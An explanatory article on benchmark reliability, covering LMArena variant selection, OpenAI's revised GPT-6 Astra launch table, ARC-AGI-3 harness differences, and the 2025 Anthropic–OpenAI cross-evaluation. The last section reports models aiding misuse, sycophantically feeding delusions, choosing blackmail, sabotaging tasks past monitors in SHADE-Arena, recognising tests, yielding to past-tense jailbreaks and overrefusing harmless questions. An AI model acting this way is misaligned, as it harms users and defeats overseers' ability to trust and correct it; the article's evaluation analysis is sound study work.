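Suppose a developer enters 27 variants that are all equally good. Each gets a slightly different rating by chance, and the developer keeps the highest. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the winner will on average look 20 points better than it is:

| Equally good variants | Average luck in the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
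| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A 20-point difference in rating changes the win rate by only 3 percentage points, but near the top of a crowded leaderboard it can move a model several places. The researchers showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is statistical noise. But a developer that keeps the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise.

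Real variants are not equally good, and this is the main source of disagreement about the size of the advantage. Let σ be the standard error of each rating and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. The highest of 27 ratings will on average exceed the variants' true mean by

$$2.0\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the share of this excess that comes from luck is σ²/(τ² + σ²). If σ is 10 and τ is 20, the winner's rating is about 45 points above the average, of which 9 are luck and 36 reflect a better model.

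Singh and colleagues estimated the total gain with a simulation. The body of their paper puts it at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants. The two figures can't both be right, since testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. LMArena criticized the simulation because its result depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had assumed. LMArena estimated the gain from luck alone at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The simple formulas above give 14, so LMArena's figure looks reasonable for what it measures.

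LMArena also argued that the bonus from luck disappears as people vote on the released model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The arithmetic supports the first point. If the winner of 27 has 1,200 votes and a 20-point bonus from luck, the bonus will fall to about 10 points when the model has 2,400 votes, and to 2 points when it has 12,000. But companies write their launch posts before most of those votes come in.

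The second point holds only if the developer releases the variant that won. Luck in choosing among 27 variants can explain about 20 of the 144 points between the two Mavericks. Most of the rest must be a real difference, so Meta had made a model that voters liked much better than the one it released.

LMArena had said that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, but the Llama 4 case had just shown that this rule could fail. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that even when the rule works, a developer can still test several variants and release the one that scores best. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and all their scores.

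### What the leaderboard changed

LMArena's September 2025 policy limited the leaderboard to publicly available models, whether offered through a download, an API or a service such as ChatGPT. A model that people had voted on before its release would carry a "preliminary" score until it received enough new votes. The policy did not explicitly require the tested and released versions to be the same.

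By April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers that wanted a score on launch day to confirm in writing that the version on the site was identical to the one they would release. If the two differed, Arena would remove the model until it could retest it. Leaderboard entries have also become more specific. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists models with their effort settings, and its entry for GPT-5.6 Sol includes the harness in brackets.

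Developers can still select among private variants. Under its latest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena lets them test several variants and shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score, but Arena has done neither.

### Tested and released versions in safety claims

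Customers lose little if a chatbot is less charming than its leaderboard score suggested, but a similar mismatch in a safety test could matter much more. Like a leaderboard score, a result on jailbreaks or deception applies only to the version tested, and a developer can train the model further, change its instructions or loosen its filters before release.

Meta reported in its launch post that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that it showed a strong political lean about as often as xAI's Grok. It did not specify whether these results came from Scout, Maverick or the experimental version. Meta also offered separate filters, such as Llama Guard, that developers could add to the models. A business that installed Maverick could not tell from the post whether the figures applied to its own set-up.

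Selection can distort safety results in the same way as ratings. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, and tests each version on 500 requests. Each version will give 10 harmful answers on average, but the lowest count among the ten will average between five and six. If the developer publishes only that result, the model appears to fail 1.1% of the time, although its real failure rate is 2%. Testing the chosen version again on new requests would remove the bias, just as fresh votes do on the leaderboard.

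For readers to check a safety comparison, the developer would have to state in the system card which version it tested, how that version differs from the product, and how many other versions it tried. Anthropic does part of this by publishing separate scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their filters. Whether the tested version matches the released one now also matters for safety leaderboards, since in October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index that ranks models by problems in real use, such as unauthorized actions and false reports of completed work.

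LMArena could expose the mismatch in Llama 4 within a week because Meta had published the weights, which let anyone run the released version. Most leading models are available only through their developers' own services. If an outsider gets a worse safety result from such a model than its developer reported, they can't tell whether the developer changed the model, its filters or its instructions after the test.

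## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: a comparison table that changed after publication

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a post that included a table of forty benchmark results for Astra and competing models. Over the next two days, the company replaced at least eight of the figures, some more than once, without noting the revisions on the page.

### What changed, and when

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article, reconstructs the sequence from archived copies of the post. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew it. The company first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing software, then that it was an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. An internet archive saved five copies between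 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the link at 3:50, when some readers still got an error message. By the time the page loaded properly, several figures had changed.

| Score | First copy | Revised to | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
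| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The last column comes from a copy of OpenAI's post dated September 5, but the revisions continued after that. Spanish, Japanese and Slovak versions from September 10 list the older Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, up from 87.8% five days earlier.

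Some of the revisions worked against Astra. Both HealthBench changes raised the score of an Anthropic model, and the higher vulnerability score for Sol, OpenAI's previous model, made Astra's improvement look smaller. But the timing of the revisions favored Astra. The version with 87.8% for Fable 5.1 was online while few people could open the page. The version that lowered that score to 78% and halved Astra's reported hallucination rate was online on the first evening that most people could read the page. By September 5 OpenAI had reversed both of those changes but kept the HealthBench changes.

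### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, harness and run. The company said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Different research teams at OpenAI produce the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so mix-ups are possible.

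Noise doesn't easily explain why the figures changed back to exactly their original values, since a new run of a noisy test would probably have given different ones. OpenAI restored Astra's 4.2% and Sol's 12.2% at the same time, so it more likely had two sets of results and changed its mind about which to publish. It has not explained how the two sets differed.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who study AI evaluation at Stanford, suspected a commercial motive. They told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions, and "it's better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. Chen said that the model version, the computing allowance, the harness and the grading are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch. The archived copies show what OpenAI published and when, but they are consistent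 with either explanation.

Reuel and Hardy also complained that the Astra system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items, and that complaint holds whatever the motive was. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was more than chance. If the benchmark had 120 items, a score of 4.2% would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the change could easily be chance. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be under half a point, and the change would need another explanation.

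The name of the benchmark is also broader than what it measures. According to OpenAI's post, it tests whether a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as which tools it can use. It does not measure how often Astra gets facts wrong in general. On a knowledge benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. A headline that gave Astra "a hallucination rate of 4.2%" would badly mislead someone relying on its answers.

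OpenAI gave two reasons for the change in Sol's vulnerability score. It told Forlini that 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers can't buy, which would make that figure too high for the product. But its footnote about the cap on steps implies that 5.5% is too low, because customers using the highest setting would not face that cap.

### Four problems out of 41

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI had tested o3. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it has 43 problems, and Epoch normally reports scores on the 41 that are not public. Every score in OpenAI's table and its revisions is consistent with a whole number of correct answers out of 41. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers, and Fable 5.1's listed score changed from the equivalent of 36 correct answers to 32, then to 34, and back to 36.

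A score of 36 out of 41 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Two runs of the same model could differ by four problems through chance alone, so OpenAI's explanation that the difference was noise is reasonable. If OpenAI did have two equally valid runs, the natural choice would have been to publish their average. The intermediate 83% is the average of 36 and 32 correct answers, although OpenAI has not said where the figure came from, and averaging in the same way doesn't produce Sol's final score.

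Small as it was, the change affected what readers could conclude about Astra and Fable 5.1. Both models attempted the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other missed can tell them apart. Astra missed one. Suppose Fable 5.1 solved 36 and also missed that one. Then there are four problems that only Astra solved and none that only Fable 5.1 solved. For two equally good models, each of those four is like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. If instead Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, the split is five to one, and a split at least that uneven comes up 22% of the time. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

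| Fable 5.1's score | Problems solved | Astra's lead | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8% | 36 | 4 problems | 12% to 22% |
| 83% | 34 | 6 problems | 3% to 7% |
| 78% | 32 | 8 problems | 1% to 2% |

Researchers usually call a difference significant when this chance is below 5%. By that rule, Astra had a significant lead over Fable 5.1 on the evening of September 3 but not on September 5.

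Astra also missed only one problem on this benchmark, so a future model could beat it by at most one problem, which is too small a margin to be evidence that the future model is better.

### Different harnesses in the same row

Astra's most widely repeated score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with the people who tried the same levels. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. Astra used a different harness from the other two.

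The reason goes back to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which appeared in July after Sol's poor result. ARC Prize's official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes but not the plan behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from turn to turn and summarized older material, a process it calls compaction. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

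When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it under both conditions on a less accessible set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the harness with OpenAI's settings the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's model what ARC Prize calls a "minimal, provider-neutral interface", and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

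The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, far above its best result with the Standard harness. The results by effort level probably also explain a change OpenAI made before publication. A draft it sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. OpenAI's table gives the best score at any effort level, which was 99.9% at "high", a setting below maximum.

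ARC Prize lists only the 7.8% score for Sol. On the day of the launch, Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who had co-written the July article, estimated on the forum Hacker News that Sol would score roughly 30% with the new settings. He agreed that the comparison in the table was "not apples-to-apples" and said OpenAI did not have the matching figure. His estimate is plausible. Multiplying Sol's official score by the proportional improvement on the public games gives 22%, and adding the improvement in percentage points gives 33%.

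| | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Reading down either column gives a fair comparison, and Astra leads by about 55 points in the first and 70 in the second. OpenAI's table instead compares the bottom right cell with the top left one, a difference of 92 points. xAI's chart for Grok 3 had a similar flaw, but Astra's lead would still have been very impressive in a fair comparison.

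One reader in the Hacker News discussion quoted a sentence from OpenAI's launch material that gave the estimate of about 30%, but the ARC-AGI-3 footnote in the September 5 copy has no such sentence. The footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but not that the other models in the row ran without those settings. TNW missed the difference too, and admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without any caveat.

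OpenAI has a good case for using its own settings. They are ordinary features of its programming interface, and its products use them, so a test without them measures something customers won't encounter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in July that he accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He saw "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considered it tolerable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. With Astra, OpenAI used general settings but left readers to find out for themselves that the harness differed within the row.

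The July comparison in The Decoder's headline was also mismatched because it set Sol's 38.3% on the easier public games against Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. On Sanders's estimate for the leaderboard's games, the two models would have been about level, and Opus 5 did not have a harness that its developer chose. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

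ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. Astra soon lost its lead anyway. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It also lists 35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose score OpenAI left blank in its table.

A gap this large would be alarming in a test of dangerous capabilities. A tester who used only a minimal harness could report that a model usually failed at a harmful task, while an attacker who switched on two publicly documented settings would find that it almost always succeeded. The developer would also have little reason to look for better settings, since the low score would support releasing the model.

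### How a table can penalize safeguards or hide them

Anthropic sells Fable with strict filters, so OpenAI had to decide how to treat the questions the filters blocked. It treated them differently in different rows of the table and described its choices in footnotes.

OpenAI printed dashes instead of scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on three biology benchmarks, LifeSciBench, GeneBench Pro and MedChemBench, because both models refused most of the questions. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also have dashes, but the footnote gives no reason for these. The three rows therefore compare Astra only with Sol, which it beats by 0.4, 4.8 and 1.9 points respectively. These results can't support a claim about how Astra compares with other companies' models in biology.

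On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5.1 refused. The 58.1% reported for Fable 5.1 is therefore partly a score for Opus 5, which got 56.4% on its own. OpenAI doesn't say how many answers Opus 5 supplied. The substitution may be one reason Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Fable 5, which got 60.9%.

In two other rows, for computer use and cybersecurity, the scores under the heading "Fable" come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. A tester can also count every refusal as a wrong answer, as Vals AI did for one of its two GPQA scores.

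A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model's filters block 55% of the questions in a test. Without the filters, the model would get 60% of all the questions right, and the blocked questions are no harder than the others. A weaker model from the same company gets 50% right.

| Treatment of blocked questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 27% |
| Let the weaker model answer them | 54.5% |
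| Test a version without filters | 60% |
| Leave the model out | a dash |

Counting refusals as errors lowers the scores of models with safeguards. It makes the filtered model look less than half as capable as it is, and its developer could improve its ranking by blocking fewer dangerous questions.

Testing a less protected version hides the effect of the safeguards instead. The 30.4% listed for Fable 5.1 on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym comes from Mythos, a version that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, but a reader could easily conclude that any Fable subscriber can get that performance. OpenAI had a sound reason to choose Mythos, because it also ran Astra and Sol without their production safeguards and Mythos is the closest match available. The match is imperfect because Mythos still has some safeguards, and any refusals would lower its score.

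The cybersecurity rows broadly measure how well a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI says that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and that the version it launched refuses the more advanced tasks. Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is therefore closer to what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, and it too is not a score for the product that customers bought on launch day. The HealthBench score for Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 filling in, is closer to what a paying customer gets. Both kinds of figure belong in a launch report, but OpenAI put them in one table, where they look alike.

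The dash loses the most information, because the refusals are themselves a safety result. "Most of the questions" could mean 51% or 99%. The refusals might reflect effective protection against biological misuse, or filters so broad that they obstruct ordinary drug research. A table could give the refusal rate and the accuracy on the remaining questions separately, but readers would also need examples of what the model refused to judge which explanation is right. The accuracy figure could still mislead, since a filter that blocks the hardest questions leaves an easier test.

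### "The world's most intelligent" model

In OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", the word "aligned" rests on a separate set of tests. For "intelligent", the obvious row to check is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 |
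| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 |

Astra ranks fourth of six, 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 and 0.3 points ahead of the OpenAI model it replaced. TNW reports that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's tests.

An index is a weighted average, and Astra could come first with different weights. The rest of the table gives OpenAI some support. Of the forty rows, 27 include a score for at least one Anthropic or Google model, and Astra leads in 21 of these, ties in one and trails in five. Several of its leads are large, such as 64.6% against 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on a test of scientific work at the command line. But six of the 21 leads are smaller than 3 points, and a company chooses which rows to include in its table. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra trails Fable 5.1 by almost 8 points.

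According to TNW, Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor in some areas, including customer support for a bank and reasoning over long texts. The two long-text rows in OpenAI's table, however, show large gains over Sol. Both come from a benchmark that OpenAI made itself, and neither includes a competitor's score. The evidence supported calling Astra "the most intelligent model in mathematics and several kinds of scientific work", but not using the phrase without that qualification.

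OpenAI made a narrower claim about programming, calling Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Competitors lead in three of the six coding rows, though never by much more than a point. On one of them, Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Astra has 67.0, Opus 5 has 68.1, and Fable 5.1 has a dash instead of a score. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70.

The other two rows cover versions of FrontierCode, which penalizes small, unrequested changes. OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, unnecessary complexity and excessive test files. In a footnote, OpenAI says that the instruction resembles one in its coding product and that nobody had optimized it for the benchmark. That may well be true, but the instruction warns against the faults that the grader penalizes, and the footnote does not say that the other models received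 it. Even with the instruction, Astra scored slightly below Fable 5 on both versions.

OpenAI was also inconsistent about accepting Anthropic's test conditions. On a computer-aided design benchmark, it published Claude scores that reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's system card. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, it rejected the modified tasks and grading described in the same system card and used the official settings. Each decision is defensible, and OpenAI disclosed both, but it did not apply a single rule to the figures in the Claude columns.

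### Corrections without a record

A table with more than a hundred figures will probably contain errors, and companies should correct them. OpenAI's corrections were hard to interpret because the post didn't list what had changed. One reader could quote 78% for Fable 5.1 on September 3 and another could quote 87.8% on September 5, both citing the same page, and neither could tell from the page why their figures differed.

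Anthropic's system cards have dated changelogs that also record errors, and Epoch AI keeps a similar one for FrontierMath. In the entry for June 12, 2026, Epoch reports that it corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, and it links to the old version. Admitting faults in 19 of the original 50 problems is embarrassing, but it lets readers see that Tier 4 scores from May and July come from different tests.

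The comparison with Anthropic is not exact, because a system card is a technical document and OpenAI made these edits in a launch post. But journalists and customers mostly read the post, so an unmarked change there reaches more people. Chen proposed to Forlini that a company that revises a benchmark figure should say what changed in the test. For Fable 5.1's mathematics score, OpenAI could have done this in one line giving the date, the old and new figures, and whether it had rerun the test, changed the settings or fixed a copying mistake. Without that line, Forlini could trace the revisions only because an outside archive had saved the page several times in one afternoon.

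## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

The scores for Claude in OpenAI's Astra table came from a competitor. A year earlier, in June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had each run their own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on August 27, including several that made the rival look better. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, and a companion post (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's.

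### How the companies ran the tests

Anthropic tested two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company included its own models for comparison, so both reports cover all six.

The companies tested models that were already on sale, using the API, the interface for outside programmers. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that they would not interrupt the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add instructions and filters that might have blocked some of the harmful answers. The companies showed each other their results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

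Anthropic mostly used an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, starting from 250 scenarios. Claude also graded the transcripts, which identified the model under test only if it had named itself. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios, and they interpret only clear differences between models.

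OpenAI relied more on fixed sets of prompts with an automatic grader. It also ran 13 simulated tasks, designed with the testing organization Apollo Research, in which an agent could gain by breaking a promise, sabotaging its work or lying about it.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's main finding was that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall". The evidence is better for o3 than for o4-mini. Later in the report, Bowman and colleagues group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse than Anthropic's best models in many respects, including cooperation with misuse, and they don't reconcile the two statements. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* simplified the finding, reporting that o3 was "better aligned" and omitting "as well".

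GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When the auditor gave them standing instructions that encouraged compliance, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, make bombs and plan attacks on sporting events. A direct request was usually enough. GPT-4.1 also drew up a high-fee portfolio with leveraged funds for a 68-year-old widow who had said she worried about volatility. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same kinds of things, but it usually gave less help and required a more elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

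o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Every model except o3 had a problem with sycophancy, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them excessively. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to get help, then began encouraging the delusions a few turns later. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. o3 was less sycophantic but not free of the problem. In one conversation in the report, it accepted a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible story of being poisoned by an oncologist and offered detailed advice on collecting evidence.

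Some results depended on the method. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 searched each model for weaknesses without assigned scenarios, in 50 runs per model. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse than Anthropic's, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models.

Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can finish an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own harness, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. This probably made OpenAI's reasoning models look safer than they were, because a model that can't keep track of its plan is less able to carry out sabotage. A year later, ARC Prize's standard harness also discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between turns,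 which made the model look bad at games.

### OpenAI's results

Claude did best on conflicts between instructions. A developer who builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which should take priority over a user's requests. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on a test in which users tried to extract a secret password from the system prompt. In longer conversations designed to talk a model out of its instructions, the two Claude models outperformed all four OpenAI models, though o3 was only slightly behind.

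The Claude models scored lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or putting it in the past tense. The score, called Goodness@0.1, is the average safety of the answers to the most successful 10% of attacks. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's deficit. One prompt was a request for ways a landlord could discreetly turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused flatly, but failed Opus 4, which explained the lawful ways to screen tenants.

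A measure based on the worst 10% of results is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose a model answers every prompt safely, but the grader wrongly gives 2% of its answers the lowest mark. Those answers make up a fifth of the worst tenth, so the model scores about 0.8 instead of 1. Some of Claude's failures were real, however. Both Claude models were more easily fooled than o3 by questions in the past tense.

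The 13 simulated tasks showed almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deceptive or forbidden behavior, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did worse. The small number of tasks limits the precision of these rates more than the number of runs does. If a model's rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average over 13 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points, and running the same tasks more times won't reduce it.

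Some models also showed evaluation awareness, meaning they recognized that they were being tested. In one task o3's written reasoning included "It's likely a honeypot", and Opus 4's reasoning raised the possibility that its task was a test of decision-making under pressure. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

### How refusals lower both errors and usefulness

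The two companies' models differed most in how often they declined to answer factual questions. OpenAI tested them without web search, using questions about real people and a set of short, difficult questions called SimpleQA. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions and made few false statements, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to the questions about people.

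If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, then

$$\text{right} = (1-r)\,a, \qquad \text{wrong} = (1-r)(1-a)$$

Raising *r* lowers both. OpenAI reports that on questions about music, Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the others right, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the others right. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

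| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 19 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 14 | 81 |
| A model that always refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Sonnet 4 gave fewer false answers than Opus 4, but it was also right only a quarter as often. A model that never answers would give no false answers. One way to count both right and wrong answers is to give a point for each right answer and subtract *c* points for each wrong one. Sonnet 4 then beats Opus 4 only if *c* is greater than 3, but a model that always refuses beats both whenever *c* is greater than 1. So Sonnet 4 is not the best of the three at any penalty.

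OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty. Its SimpleQA results leave room for doubt, because the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as o3, which nearly always answered. Refusing mainly the questions a model would get wrong should improve that ratio. Either the Claude models knew fewer of the answers to begin with, or their refusals did not distinguish well between what they knew and what they didn't.

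Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance was in between, with OpenAI's models refusing more and Anthropic's answering more, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. The problem is also smaller in ordinary use, since models of that period answered nearly all such questions correctly when web search was on.

### Why a result that favors a rival is stronger evidence

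A company launching a model will say it is safer than the competition if any test supports the claim, and with enough tests, one usually will. The claim therefore gives a reader little information. A company has no such motive to report that a competitor's model is as safe as its own or safer, so it is unlikely to do so unless its tests showed this.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds that a claim is true should be multiplied by

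$$\frac{P(\text{the company publishes the claim, if it is true})}{P(\text{the company publishes the claim, if it is false})}$$

This example uses invented numbers and a reader who starts out 50% confident in each claim. If a company has a 90% chance of calling its own model safer when that is true and a 60% chance when it is false, it is 1.5 times as likely to make the claim when it is true, and the reader's confidence should rise to 60%. If the company has a 40% chance of reporting that a rival's model is safer when that is true and a 5% chance when it is false, the ratio is 8, and the reader's confidence should rise to 89%.

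Anthropic's praise for o3 went against the tester's own interest, as did OpenAI's results on instruction conflicts. OpenAI's hand check of the jailbreak results may be the best example, since its models were ahead and its staff explained most of the lead away. Anthropic's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse favored the tester, but OpenAI's response supports it. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic's tests had identified room for improvement and said that its newer model, GPT-5, was much better at resisting misuse.

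Even an unbiased test can be inaccurate, though, and the two companies had less to lose by being candid than they might have. GPT-5 had come out in early August, so o3 was no longer OpenAI's newest product by the time Anthropic praised it. Both companies also had a reason to be polite, since each knew the other was about to publish a report on its rival's models.

### Tests designed around the tester's own models

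A test can favor a rival for reasons unrelated to safety. For its instruction-conflict test, OpenAI had people attack its own models until they found conversations in which the attack succeeded, then replayed them to other models. OpenAI therefore expected the Claude models to do well, though they might have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI also developed almost all of the 13 simulated tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. In the invented example above, suppose such a test would make the rival look safer 20% of the time when it wasn't, instead of 5%. The ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the reader's confidence should be 67%.

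Anthropic had the same problem with a set of fictional scenarios in which a model can choose blackmail, because its researchers had written them with Claude's known faults in mind. They also had to modify the scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models. In the modified version, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues say these figures aren't comparable with the other models', and they treat the scenarios as proof that models can behave this way rather than as a way to rank them.

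Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models through an unfamiliar interface. Its auditor used a text-only harness that Anthropic's engineers had optimized for Claude, instead of OpenAI's own mechanism for using tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it. Anthropic thinks this barely affected its results on misuse and sycophancy, but it makes the results on deception and self-preservation hard to interpret, and Anthropic published no scores for those. The auditor also tested the Claude models with extended reasoning switched off. This could have put them at a disadvantage against o3, although OpenAI found that reasoning sometimes made the Claude models less safe.

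OpenAI tested all the models under matching conditions, which meant not testing its own models as customers use them. Its API has a separate channel for developers' instructions, which Claude's API lacks, so OpenAI put those instructions in the system prompt for every model. OpenAI's models scored lower this way in a test where a model playing a math tutor must not reveal the answer. With the separate channel, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

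Both companies said they were not attempting exact comparisons. They also left out some important models. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro because its tools did not work with that model's interface, and GPT-5 came out after the testing period. By late August, Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, which it said was significantly better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse. A customer could not have relied on either report to choose between the two companies' best models on the day of publication.

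### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

On August 1, 2025, after the tests but before the reports were published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products.

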